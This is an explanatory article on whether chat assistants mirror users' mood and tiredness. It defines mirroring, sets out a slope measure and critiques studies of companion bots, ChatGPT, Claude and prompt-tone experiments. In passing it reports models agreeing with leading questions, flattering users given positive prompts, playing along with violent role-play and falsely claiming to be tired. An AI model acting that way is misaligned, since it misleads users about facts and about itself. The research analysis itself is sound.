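# Do AI assistants mirror a user's mood and tiredness, and how can it be measured?

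## What counts as mirroring a user's mood?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often change their answers when users mention how they are doing. A sad user may get softer wording than someone who asks the same thing in a neutral tone, and a thrilled user may get a lot of exclamation marks. Affect mirroring is a shift in the emotional tone of the reply in the same direction as the tone of the user's message. "Affect" here means mood or emotion as it shows in the text, whether or not the user or the program actually feels it. Research on how assistants respond to emotion is fairly extensive, but there is much less on tiredness and the time of day, and most of it consists of reports from users.

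People use "mirroring" to mean anything from offering a sympathetic phrase to changing voice entirely. We can distinguish these uses with one example. Suppose a user whose spreadsheet sum lacks a closing bracket writes, "It's 1 a.m. and I'm exhausted, can you fix this formula?" The message contains a request and two disclosures, meaning statements by the user about their own state or situation. "I'm exhausted" describes a state, while "It's 1 a.m." gives only the time, though most readers will infer a mood from it.

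### Six replies to one message

The plainest reply is "Add a closing bracket after B12." Nothing in it reflects the hour or the user's exhaustion, so it counts as no reaction.

A model could also write "Sounds like a long day. Add a closing bracket after B12." This is acknowledgement, because the model mentions the user's state without changing its own tone. It would be mirroring if the reply itself sounded weary, as in "Ugh, long night. Looks like there's a bracket missing after B12."

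"Quick one, you're nearly done! Just add a bracket after B12" is a complementary response rather than a mirroring one, because its emotional tone differs from the user's in order to help. The user here is tired, so the reply is cheerful. If the user were panicking, a complementary reply would more likely be calm.

Another reply, "Add a bracket after B12. And please go to bed, the spreadsheet will still be there tomorrow," is caretaking, which is unrequested advice about the user's wellbeing. If the user had asked whether to carry on or get some sleep, the same words would be an answer rather than caretaking.

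The sixth reply, "I'm tired too, but let's have a look," is a special case of mirroring because the model claims to be tired itself. Whether or not models have feelings, nothing in how they work corresponds to having stayed awake too long. It makes sense to count such claims separately, since a reply can mirror the user's tiredness without one. "Ugh, long night" is a borderline case because it doesn't specify whose night was long.

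A reply can mix these, for example by groaning along with the user and also telling them to go to bed. Mirroring is a change in how the model writes, so a single reply isn't enough to identify it. Some assistants are chummy with everyone, and if a model also writes "ugh" to a well-rested user with a broken formula, the groan is just its usual style. Identifying mirroring requires comparing the reply with what the same model would write to the same request if the user hadn't mentioned their mood or tiredness.

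Existing tests of chat models do not always separate mirroring a user's mood from acknowledging it. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, built a 480-item benchmark, one part of which scores "emotion matching". They distinguish this from simple mirroring because the tone should fit the particulars of the situation as well as the user's mood. In their example, a user is disappointed because a boyfriend has cancelled a long-planned trip to an amusement park. The failed reply tells the user not to be too disappointed and suggests a new hobby. The good reply compares the feeling to a balloon deflating and adds that such a letdown stings. In the terms used here, the good reply both takes on a subdued tone (mirroring) and names the feeling (acknowledgement), so we cannot tell from a high score which of the two earned it.

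Results from Lv and colleagues suggest that matching a mood and helping with it are, at least sometimes, separate skills. They compared replies from nine models in pairs and turned the wins into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where higher is better. In English, GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, came last on emotion matching, at 653 against 1,090 for the leader, but second on "emotion regulation", which concerns how well the coping advice suits the situation. In Chinese, it did poorly on both. They also found that models that relied on stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel" got lower ratings, so a reply can acknowledge a feeling and still be rated poorly.

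### Valence, arousal and the mirroring slope

Saying that a reply moved "in the same direction" requires a scale. Researchers commonly use two, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense or activated it is). Panic and gloom are both unpleasant, but panic is high in arousal and gloom is low. Among pleasant emotions, delight is higher in arousal than contentment. Exhaustion is low in arousal and usually a little unpleasant.

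The mirroring slope is how much the reply's affect changes for each unit of change in the user's affect. Suppose valence is measured on a scale from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant). A user sends a neutral request (0) and gets a mildly friendly reply (+1). The user then sends a gloomy version of the same request (−2). The user's valence has dropped by two units, and the slope depends on the valence of the new reply.

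| Valence of the new reply | Movement from +1 | Slope | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | none | 0 | no mirroring |
| 0 | down 1 | 0.5 | damped mirroring |
| −1 | down 2 | 1 | full match |
| −2 | down 3 | 1.5 | amplification |
| +2 | up 1 | −0.5 | compensation |

A slope between 0 and 1 counts as damped mirroring, a slope above 1 as amplification, and a slope below 0 as compensation. Two messages can illustrate the idea, but estimating a slope reliably requires many messages and a consistent way to score the replies.

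The slope compares changes in mood, not levels, so an assistant can stay more cheerful than its users throughout and still have a slope of exactly 1. In the row for a full match, for example, the reply ends at −1, which is still a notch brighter than the user, as it was before.

A model can also have different slopes for different scales or moods. If it gives a serious, steady reply to someone in a panic, it mirrors the user's drop in valence but compensates for their rise in arousal. A model might also match joy and compensate for despair. Averaging those two responses could give a slope near zero, as if the model didn't respond to the user's mood.

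This scale measures how a reply's tone changes, so it has no separate place for acknowledgement and caretaking, which are part of the reply's content. They can still distort the measurement. For example, a crude scorer that counts gloomy words will record "That sounds exhausting" as mirroring even though the tone stayed level.

### What psychologists have found in people

In communication accommodation theory, which describes how people adjust their speech to one another, "convergence" means moving closer to the other person's style. Giles, Coupland and Coupland, in *Communication, context, and consequence*, imagine someone who talks at 50 words per minute and meets someone who talks at 100. Speeding up to 100 is full convergence, speeding up to 75 is partial, and going past 100 is overshooting. The speaker who reaches 75 has covered half the gap, much as a model with a slope of 0.5 follows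 half of the user's change in mood. However, convergence concerns the distance between two speakers, while the slope concerns how one responds when the other changes.

On this theory, a human partner who got the 1 a.m. message would shift towards the sender's style and write a shorter, plainer reply, though the size of the shift varies from person to person. People can also converge on some features and not others. Giles and colleagues describe French Canadian shoppers in 1970s Montreal who asked, in fluent English, for a French-speaking shop assistant. They converged in the language they used but not in what they asked for. A chat reply could likewise copy the user's lower case and short sentences while staying cheerful, so anyone who reports mirroring has to specify which feature changed.

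People also shift their speech away from each other's. In an experiment that Giles and colleagues recount, an English-sounding speaker asked learners of Welsh why they bothered with a "dying language with a dismal future", and the learners answered in broader Welsh accents than before. Such divergence makes a negative slope harder to interpret, because calm towards a panicking user and coolness towards a hostile one both move against the user's affect, but only the calm is meant to help.

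Another finding from the same literature is that speakers adjust to how they believe the other person speaks. When two people who sounded alike thought that they differed in status, each shifted towards the speech they expected from the other, so their speech became less alike. Likewise, a model can mirror only the mood that it detects. Lv and colleagues included a task on emotions that speakers concealed behind politeness or sarcasm, and no model got more than 38 percent right in English. The scoring required an exact match from a list of 62 emotions, so the figure overstates how badly the models misread the speakers. Still, a low slope can mean that a model failed to detect the mood, rather than that it detected the mood and didn't mirror it.

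Accommodation concerns style, whereas in emotional contagion one person "catches" another's emotion. *Mechanisms of emotional contagion* (Hatfield, Cacioppo and Rapson, 1993) treats it as a family of phenomena with several causes. In the best-known version, reviewed in *New Perspectives on Emotional Contagion* (Hatfield, Bensman and colleagues, 2014), people automatically copy each other's faces, voices and postures, the copied expression affects how they feel, and their emotions converge. A partner in the same room as the tired user would start to sag a little without deciding to. Anger should spread this way too. Hatfield and colleagues argue that someone who faces a powerful, angry opponent catches the anger very briefly before fear overwhelms it.

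This kind of contagion doesn't spread well through typed words. In a 1992 experiment that Hatfield and colleagues describe, people's judgments of what someone else felt followed what that person claimed to feel, while their own emotions followed the person's nonverbal signs. A typed "I'm exhausted" has no nonverbal signs, so it should tell a human reader that the sender is tired without making the reader tired too. But in an older account, which goes back to Adam Smith, people come to share a feeling by imagining themselves in the other's place, and words are enough for that.

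In *Emotional Mimicry as Social Regulation*, Hess and Fischer (2013) doubted that people mimic emotions automatically. They defined "emotional mimicry" as the imitation of another person's emotional expression and reviewed 40 studies of it, most of which measured facial muscle activity while people looked at pictures or videos of faces. People did smile more at smiles and frown more at frowns. But the great majority of the studies covered only happiness and anger, and there was little sign that people copy the specific expression of fear or disgust. On this evidence, people match valence, meaning whether an emotion is positive or negative. In one study, they did not even need to see the expression. Participants who looked at neutral faces and were told that the person was angry, sad or happy made the corresponding face. This is about as close as the facial research comes to the situation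 of someone who has only text to read.

Hess and Fischer concluded that people mimic someone when they are open to some bond with that person, and that mimicry tends to strengthen the bond. *Mimicking emotions* (Fischer and Hess, 2017) therefore predicts that people will mimic smiles and sadness more readily than anger or disgust. People do copy anger when it is directed at a common enemy. A friendly partner should therefore join in when a user curses a spreadsheet, but not curse back when the user is angry at the partner. This explanation is not settled, however. *Mimicry eases prediction and thereby smoothens social interactions* (2022), a reply to a later statement of their view, argues that mimicry's core function is to make other people's behaviour easier to predict, with smoother relations as a by-product.

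A matching expression also isn't always mimicry. Hess and Fischer point out that someone who frowns at an angry face may be sharing the anger or may just be annoyed at the person. In an experiment in *Matching Your Face or Appraising the Situation*, participants caught anger from angry faces without frowning any more than usual. Even in people, who certainly have inner states, outward expression doesn't always match feeling, which is a good reason to define mirroring in a chat model by the text alone.

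Matching someone's mood is weak evidence of concern for them, even among people. The social psychologist C. Daniel Batson separated two responses to someone else's trouble that look alike from outside. Empathic concern is feeling for the other person and wishing them to be better off. Personal distress is one's own upset at seeing theirs, and it mainly produces a wish for that upset to stop. A distressed partner may well match the user's mood, then talk about their own bad night or find a reason to leave the conversation. Concern predicts no particular tone, since a concerned partner might commiserate, stay calm, or fix the formula as fast as possible so that the user can sleep. A test for concern in a chat model therefore has to vary what would help the user separately from how the user sounds.

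### What a chat model has to go on

In a typed conversation, a chat model works from its context, the text it takes in before replying, and can't see the user's face or hear their voice. The context includes the user's message, with its typos and capitals, and whatever came earlier in the conversation. It usually also includes a system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer or operator that come before the user's message. An operator might instruct the assistant to be warm, to be brief, or never to comment on anyone's health, and one such line could change the reply to the 1 a.m. message more than the word "exhausted" does. The system prompt may also give the date and time. If the hour appears in neither the system prompt nor the user's messages, the model generally can't determine that it is late.

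The rest is habit learned in training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, many of which contain conversations. People in these conversations often respond to a complaint about a late night with a groan, and a model that has learned to predict text well will have picked up that pattern. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant with a set character, using example answers and often reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between replies serve as the reward. Post-training could strengthen the groan, replace it with stock sympathy or remove it. Lv and colleagues suspect that current post-training favours the surface forms of empathy over reasoning about the user's feelings. Their experiment compared finished models from different companies, which differ in much besides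 their post-training, so this remains untested.

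## Do chatbots match users' emotions in real conversations?

Most real conversations with chatbots are private, so *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) used screenshots that users had posted on Reddit. The bots in them were companions, meaning chatbots from services such as Replika and Character.AI that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Chu and colleagues concluded that these bots both mirror and amplify users' emotions. Their data give some support for mirroring but very little for amplification.

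### Thirty thousand screenshots

The posts date from January 2022 to December 2023 and come from forums such as r/CharacterAI and r/Replika. A model that can read images transcribed the screenshots into more than 30,000 dialogues with 216,345 turns. Three annotators checked 200 screenshots and judged the transcripts to be about 90 percent accurate. A typical excerpt has five turns, about three of them from the bot.

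Chu and colleagues then ran every turn through an emotion classifier, a program trained on labelled Reddit comments to estimate which emotions a text expresses. The classifier gives each emotion a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the researchers kept the scores for eight emotions. For example, "I passed my exam!!" might get 0.9 for joy, 0.2 for optimism and 0 for the rest.

Chu and colleagues first compared users' and bots' emotions across whole dialogues. On average, the bots expressed less anger and disgust than the users and more joy, optimism and sadness. The researchers also represented the user's and the bot's emotions in each dialogue as two curves and measured how closely the curves followed each other, allowing for some lag between them. Curves from the same dialogue were closer than curves paired at random from different dialogues.

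Next, they paired each user message with the reply that immediately followed. The message and reply shared a dominant emotion much more often than expected by chance. Cosine similarity, which measures how alike two lists of numbers are, averaged 0.46 between their emotion scores. For each emotion, they also estimated how much the bot's score rose for each one-unit rise in the user's score, which is close to the mirroring slope described earlier.

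| Emotion | Slope | Bot's average compared with the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.333 | higher |
| Love | 0.308 | no clear difference |
| Optimism | 0.191 | higher |
| Sadness | 0.166 | higher |
| Disgust | 0.118 | lower |
| Anger | 0.113 | lower |
| Fear | 0.089 | no clear difference |
| Surprise | 0.068 | no clear difference |

(The text of the paper gives 0.089 as the lowest slope, but its table has 0.068 for surprise. Nothing important depends on this.)

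Last, Chu and colleagues tested how bots respond to sudden spikes in emotion. They found the first user turn in each dialogue in which an emotion scored above 0.5, and compared the bot's reply with the bots' overall average for that emotion. Replies after a spike were above average for all eight emotions. The claim about amplification is based mainly on this result.

### How much do the numbers prove?

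Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. It can fall below 0, to as low as −1, only if some of the numbers are negative, and emotion scores never are. Chu and colleagues tested whether their average of 0.46 was above zero. A positive average was almost certain, because any exchange in which the user and the bot share even a trace of an emotion scores above zero, and no exchange can score below it.

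A bot that ignores its users' emotions could score just as high. Suppose that half of the users' messages are purely joyful and half are purely angry, and that the bot's replies have the same split but in random order. The similarity will be 1 in the half of exchanges where the emotions match and 0 in the rest, so the average will be 0.5, which is higher than the real bots' average. Actual messages are more varied, so the real chance level may well be lower. It could be calculated from the data by shuffling the replies and computing the average again. Chu and colleagues used this kind of shuffle for the curves, but they compared the cosine similarity only with zero.

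The slopes are better evidence, since a bot that ignored its users would have slopes near zero. All eight are positive but far below 1, so they show damped mirroring at most. When a user's joy score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the bot's rises by about 0.27. For anger, the bot's score rises by only 0.09. The true slopes may be somewhat steeper, because errors in scoring the users' messages tend to flatten a slope. The scores also reflect the classifier's confidence that an emotion is present, which isn't quite the same as the emotion's intensity. But amplification would require a slope above 1, and the steepest slope here is about a third.

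The spike test can't show amplification either, because it compares a bot's reply with the bots' average rather than with the user's message. Suppose the average reply scores 0.05 for anger, and a bot answers a furious message that scores 0.8 with a reply that scores 0.15. The reply is three times as angry as usual but less than a fifth as angry as the user. Chu and colleagues framed the test as a choice between escalation (a reply above the bots' average) and deflection (a reply below it), so a bot that mirrors its users only slightly counts as escalating. The rises were statistically very clear, with t-values of 24 for anger and 41 for joy, but with this many dialogues even a small rise would be. To show amplification, they would have needed to find that the bots' scores rose by more than the users' did.

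Some of the extra sadness in the bots' replies could also come from the bots acknowledging users' feelings, since a phrase such as "It must be so sad to lose her" may score as sad.

### The shared-topic problem

Even a reliable slope may not mean that the bot reacted to the user's mood, since the topic alone could make a reply sound sad. Suppose a user writes, "My dog died last night and I don't know what to do with her things." A businesslike reply would mention the dog, her blankets and perhaps a shelter that takes donations, and a classifier might rate it as sad because of its subject. In conversation logs, users choose their own topics, and sad users mostly talk about sad things, so a correlation between the user's emotion and the bot's can't show whether the bot responded to the mood or the topic.

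The random pairs that Chu and colleagues used for the curves don't solve this problem. Shuffling might pair a user whose dog has died with a bot reply from someone else's flirtation, which removes both the bot's reaction to the user's mood and the topic they shared. Their regression gave each dialogue its own baseline, which should remove part of the topic's effect. But topics also shift within a conversation, and two or three exchanges provide little data for estimating a baseline. The emotions of users and bots on the forums also rose and fell together from month to month, but the subjects people posted about presumably changed over that time too.

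Role-play makes the problem worse. A good part of the material was romantic or erotic, and the bots often narrated gestures such as blushing or smirking. A bot that plays along with a love scene will write loving lines whatever mood the person at the keyboard is in, which may be one reason why love and joy have the steepest slopes. When users sent violent or sexual messages, the bots played along in roughly 60 to 70 percent of cases, according to labels that Chu and colleagues got from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. (The labels matched human judgments only 61 percent of the time, so the figure is rough.)

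The slope for anger can combine very different kinds of exchange. In one of their examples, a user claims to have murdered the bot's entire family, and the bot calls the user a monster and says it is very mad. The bot's anger fits the story, but nothing in the user's message suggests that the user was angry. In another, a user swears at the bot and the bot screams back in rage. This reply does mirror the user by the definition used here, but the two are quarreling. Both examples differ from a bot joining in when a user curses a spreadsheet, but all three could contribute to the slope.

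Researchers can compare conversations on the same topic and check whether the replies still differ with the user's mood. These conversations can still differ in many other ways, so experiments that keep the request the same and vary only the mood isolate its effect better.

The screenshots also aren't a fair sample of what the bots wrote. People post chats that are funny, shocking or touching, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations. A moderation tool gave 27 percent of the dialogues a high score for harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm, a share that is unlikely to be typical. It isn't obvious which way this selection biases the slopes. Users probably don't post dull, polite replies to grief, and if such replies are missing, the bots will look more responsive than they were. But people also have reason to post a comically cheerful reply to a tragedy, and a surplus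 of those would make the bots look less responsive.

It is hard to be sure who followed whom, because an excerpt may begin in the middle of a long conversation, after the bot has already set the tone. Users were the first to reach a strong emotion for seven of the eight emotions, which fits with the bots reacting to them. The bots were also companion products from 2022 and 2023, built to be affectionate, so the slopes may not apply to today's companions, let alone to assistants used for tasks like fixing a formula.

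### A trial of ChatGPT

In the introduction to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier work, writing that chatbots mirror the emotional sentiment of users' messages. They didn't test this in their own four-week trial of a general assistant, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI.

Fang and colleagues tested how different versions of ChatGPT affect the people who use it. The 981 participants who finished the trial chatted for at least five minutes a day with GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's standard model at the time. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics the participants chose.

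The closest result on mirroring is about self-disclosure, or how much each side revealed of its own experiences, thoughts and feelings. An LLM judge (a language model that scores texts) rated both sides of each conversation. In text chats, ChatGPT's average level was similar to the participants', while in voice chats the participants revealed less. Fang and colleagues took the similarity in text as a sign of more "conversational mirroring". But the averages could be similar without mirroring, which would require ChatGPT to reveal more to users who revealed more themselves. An assistant that revealed the same amount to everybody would produce the same result if that amount happened to be close to the participants' average.

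The trial also has data on acknowledgement and caretaking. Automated classifiers labelled 47 percent of ChatGPT's messages in text chats as empathetic and 15 percent as validating the user's feelings. They found reminders about emotional self-care in 27 percent, but that figure doesn't separate unrequested reminders, which would be caretaking, from answers to people who had asked for advice. The engaging voice was empathetic in 43 percent of its messages and the neutral voice in 29 percent. The two voices differed only in their system prompts, so changing the instructions was enough to produce that gap.

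The results on participants' wellbeing are mixed. People who chatted for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. But they chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led them to chat more. On average, both loneliness and time spent with other people fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

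One exploratory finding bears on mirroring. Participants who believed that the chatbot was affected by their emotions and shared them were more emotionally dependent on it at the end. Participants socialised more with other people if they believed that it recognised their negative emotions and was concerned about them. Both links were small, and neither establishes causation. They also rest on participants' beliefs about ChatGPT, which may not have closely matched how it wrote. Still, people may react differently to a chatbot that seems to share their feelings than to one that seems to care about those feelings.

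### Millions of conversations, few of them emotional

In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied real use on a much larger scale. They ran automated classifiers on more than three million voice conversations, without any human reading them. One classifier flags assistant messages that look like mirroring, but it doesn't compare them with what ChatGPT would have written to a user in another mood. Phang and colleagues note that a model with an engaging personality may express affection regardless of what the user does.

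The design also misses a lot of ordinary mirroring, because the detailed classifiers' results count only in conversations that a first pass has marked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, dependence or problematic use. If a user is delighted that a spreadsheet finally works and ChatGPT responds with delight too, the exchange will most likely be recorded as having no mirroring.

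Their work also shows how logs can mislead. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of the classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text chats. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, ChatGPT showed more emotional cues in text. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Users also choose their topics, so a link between their mood and the tone of the replies could be misleading for the same reason.

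The trial also hints that users don't simply adopt a chatbot's manner, at least over four weeks. The engaging voice used more emotional cues than the neutral one, but its users didn't clearly use more of their own.

Strong emotion is rare in these logs. Even among some 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations, though a few did so in more than half. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found a similar pattern for Claude. Out of about 4.5 million conversations, an automated tool classed 131,484 (2.9 percent) as affective, meaning that people came for advice, coaching, counselling, company or romantic role-play. An average over all conversations would therefore be a poor measure of how an assistant treats someone who is distressed.

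Anthropic also measured how the mood of such conversations changes, leaving out the role-play. It rated users' messages from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive) and compared each user's first three messages with the last three. Users ended slightly more positive than they began, which Anthropic read as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce or amplify negative patterns. Anthropic mentions a simpler explanation in a footnote. People tend to describe their problem first and discuss it in more neutral language later, which would raise the score whatever Claude wrote.

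A larger problem is that these ratings cover only the users' side. Without ratings of Claude's replies, nobody can calculate the slope that measures how strongly Claude's mood follows the user's, and a user's mood can improve even if Claude mirrors it. Suppose Claude follows a user's mood with a slope of 0.5, the user follows Claude's with the same slope, and nothing else affects either of them. A user who starts 2 points below neutral gets a reply 1 point gloomier than usual, then writes back only half a point below neutral. The gloom would deepen only if the product of the two slopes were greater than 1. The absence of downward spirals is therefore some evidence against strong amplification on both sides, but it is also consistent with mirroring whose effect fades with each reply.

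Anthropic also found that Claude resisted or challenged the user in fewer than 10 percent of supportive conversations. The low rate could be a worry for other reasons, but it isn't evidence of mirroring, because a model can go along with everything a panicking user asks for while staying calm.

### Angry posts and neutral replies

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, measured the emotion of models' replies, though not in conversations with users. They gave 23,100 Twitter and Reddit posts about climate change to four models (Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku). In one task, the model simply received the post and replied, while in the other it continued the text as though it were the author.

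The replies were mostly calmer than the posts. More than half of Gemma's replies on Reddit were neutral, whether the post was angry, sad, fearful, disgusted, joyful or surprised. Claude and Llama 3.3 also leaned towards neutral. When the models continued a post as its author, they generally kept more of the anger and fear. Gemma continued 34 percent of the angry Reddit posts in an angry tone.

Both tasks used the same posts, so the comparison holds the topic constant. A model can evidently discuss an infuriating subject without sounding furious, so a shared topic doesn't necessarily lead to a shared emotion. The model's role matters too, which fits the suspicion that role-play accounts for part of what Chu and colleagues found in companion bots.

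The slope can still differ from zero when most replies are neutral. On Reddit, 21 percent of Gemma's replies to disgusted posts were angry, compared with 14 percent of its replies to surprised posts. Gemma seems to respond slightly to the tone of the post, but shared topics could also explain the difference, since disgusted and surprised people write about different things.

A friend who read these posts might well have become angry too, since people do copy anger at a common enemy, such as those they blame for climate change. The models in Xu and colleagues' test mostly did not. But the posts were written for the public, rather than to an assistant by someone describing their day or asking for help. These models, which date from 2024, may stay calm when responding to public arguments but mirror emotions when someone confides in them.

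## What changes when only the user's mood is varied?

Experiments that keep the request the same and vary only the user's mood avoid the shared-topic problem in companion-bot logs. Several groups have tried something like this, but most measured something other than the tone of the replies, such as whether an answer was correct or how strongly the model endorsed a plan.

The experiments also introduce mood in different ways. In some, the user mentions a feeling, as in "I've been feeling sad lately". In others, the user praises or scolds the model, or asks a slanted question. A model could react to a scolding or a slanted question without reacting to the user's mood, so the results aren't always comparable.

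### Models echo joy more often than anger

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, measured how often a reply expressed the same emotion as the message. They gave thousands of Reddit-style messages to two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama 3.2-3B. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, labeled each message and reply as neutral or as one of six emotions. Without a system prompt, the results were as follows.

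| Emotion of the message | Qwen replies with the same emotion | Llama replies with the same emotion | Share of Qwen's replies with this emotion that answered a matching message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 83% | 88% | 64% |
| Joy | 81% | 58% | 37% |
| Sadness | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Fear | 40% | 37% | 81% |
| Anger | 18% | 16% | 62% |
| Surprise | 17% | 9% | 84% |
| Disgust | 14% | 8% | 88% |

The last column is needed because a model may express some emotions whatever the user's mood. Only 37 percent of Qwen's joyful replies answered a joyful message, so Qwen often sounded cheerful to people who weren't. It replied joyfully to 81 percent of joyful messages, and the two columns imply that it also did so for roughly a quarter of the messages that contained no joy, though the exact rate depends on the mix of messages. By the same calculation, it replied angrily to 18 percent of angry messages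 and about 2 percent of the others.

Qwen therefore followed both joy and anger, but joy much more closely. An angry message made an angry reply several times more likely, but more than four in five angry messages got a reply in another tone. Qwen followed sadness more closely than anger but less closely than joy, so averaging sadness and anger into one figure for "negative" moods would be misleading.

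The shared-topic problem partly remains, because each message appeared in only one mood. The labels are also imperfect. Zhang and Zhong give "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" as an example of sadness. Random labeling errors would make the models look less responsive than they were.

Zhang and Zhong kept the messages the same and changed the system prompt. When the prompt included "You are very emotional", the share of sad messages that got a sad reply from Qwen rose from 56 to 95 percent. But Qwen also wrote sad replies to almost everyone else, and only 15 percent of its sad replies were to sad messages. This looks more like a change in Qwen's default tone than closer matching of the user's mood.

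Another system prompt told the models to stay calm and composed. Zhang and Zhong describe its effect as minimal. That is fair for Llama, but Qwen's angry replies to angry messages fell from 18 to 6 percent. One line from an operator can apparently remove most of the little anger a model echoes, at least in models this small. Both models are now well behind current ones.

*Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) reports a similar pattern in an older experiment, in which ChatGPT and two early open models, Vicuna and Alpaca, replied to Twitter posts. The sentiment of the replies rose and fell with that of the posts, more so for Vicuna and Alpaca than for ChatGPT, but the replies were more positive than the posts overall.

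### Do negative prompts get positive replies?

Bardol (2025) claims in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* that GPT-4 compensates for users' negativity, and calls this "emotional rebound". That would mean a negative mirroring slope. According to the abstract, negative prompts led to negative answers only about 14 percent of the time.

Bardol wrote three versions of each of 52 questions and collected one answer to each version. The neutral version of one question asks whether coffee improves concentration. The "positive" version says this is obvious and asks the model to confirm it, while the "negative" version calls the claim dubious and also asks for agreement. Both are leading questions that a cheerful person could ask, so neither discloses the user's mood.

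GPT-4 rated its own answers as positive, negative or neutral, but the instructions defined these as an affirmative, negative or neutral position on the question, so the outcome isn't mood either. "No, coffee doesn't help" would count as negative even if GPT-4 worded it kindly.

| Wording of the question | Positive answers | Neutral answers | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 26 of 52 | 25 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
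| Neutral | 8 of 52 | 38 of 52 | 6 of 52 |
| Negative | 18 of 52 | 28 of 52 | 6 of 52 |

(These counts come from the percentages in Bardol's main table. The abstract's 14 percent is the share of negative answers to all 156 prompts, and the text elsewhere gives 14 of 52 for the negative ones.)

Negatively worded questions and neutral questions got the same small number of negative answers. The negative wording did raise the number of positive answers, from 8 to 18, which is the supposed rebound. A simpler explanation is that the model was agreeing with the user. If someone calls the benefits of coffee dubious and asks, "Don't you think so?", an affirmative answer could mean "Yes, they are dubious." Leading questions in both directions got more affirmative answers than neutral questions did, as we would expect from a model that tends to agree.

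In Bardol's table for sensitive topics such as justice and drugs, the ratings vary a lot with the wording, although Bardol claims that the effect of wording disappears on those topics. Overall, the experiment gives little reason to think that GPT-4's answers become more cheerful when the user's wording is gloomy.

### Praise, anger and blame

In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) randomly assigned 200 American employees with supervisory duties to praise GPT-4o, get angry at it, blame it or stay neutral. Participants first asked the model to write a public statement for a toy company whose product had led to health complaints. They then used their assigned tone to ask for improvements twice. After exclusions, 131 people remained in the analysis. GPT-4o was already an old model when the paper appeared.

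Four raters who didn't know the assigned tone scored how much the statement improved, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (substantially). The average was 2.84 for neutral participants, 3.70 for those who told GPT-4o to be proud of its work and 3.53 for those who expressed anger. The average for those who told it to be ashamed was 3.32, which wasn't reliably different from neutral. The gain from praise was fairly large, about two thirds of the typical spread between scores.

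The study by Bernays and colleagues doesn't measure mirroring, because the raters scored the quality of a press statement. GPT-4o could have answered the angry participants with an apology, irritation or no comment at all, and the scores would be the same. The emotion alone may not explain the improvement, either. Participants wrote their own prompts, and someone told to complain angrily may also explain in more detail what is wrong. The researchers adjusted for prompt length, which only partly deals with this problem.

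In a second task, GPT-4o advised on whether the company should warn its customers, risking collapse and 200 lost jobs, or stay silent and put the public at risk. This part of the study can't support any conclusion about advice, partly because the paper reports the result inconsistently. According to the results section, GPT-4o put less weight on the public interest when participants were angry and less on the company's interests when they blamed it. According to the abstract, anger lowered the weight on the company and blame raised the weight on the public. The overall tests also narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. For the company's interests, the reported average under blame was 1.08 with a standard deviation of 0.99, which is impossible on the paper's 1-to-5 scale.

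Bernays and colleagues also tested whether the tone people used with ChatGPT affected how they wrote to other people. Participants had to write their own reply to an email from a fictional subordinate, Jamie, who admitted forgetting a testing step before a product release. To catch people who used a chatbot anyway, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious" and excluded the 19 replies that contained it.

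| Rating of the email (1 to 5) | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
| Hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

The people who had blamed ChatGPT were clearly harsher on Jamie than those who had praised it. But the paper reports no reliable difference between either group and the neutral one, so it is unclear whether blaming made people harsher, praising made them kinder, or both. The participants had also just spent two tasks writing blame or praise on instruction, so their emails may have continued a tone they had practised, regardless of the model's replies.

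### Does a positive prompt get more flattery?

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* that positive prompts make a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small and now superseded OpenAI model, for feedback on arguments, maths solutions and poems, both with and without a line added to the prompt expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity. People wrote 17 of these lines, and GPT-4o mini wrote another 415.

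GPT-4o mini then judged which of the two pieces of feedback was more positive. A score of 0.5 means the extra line made no difference, and a higher score means it made the feedback more positive. The ranges below cover the three kinds of work.

| Extra line | Written by people | Written by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.46 to 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| Encouragement | 0.39 to 0.53 | 0.61 to 0.73 |
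| Anger | 0.40 to 0.52 | 0.50 to 0.56 |
| Insecurity | 0.37 to 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.27 |

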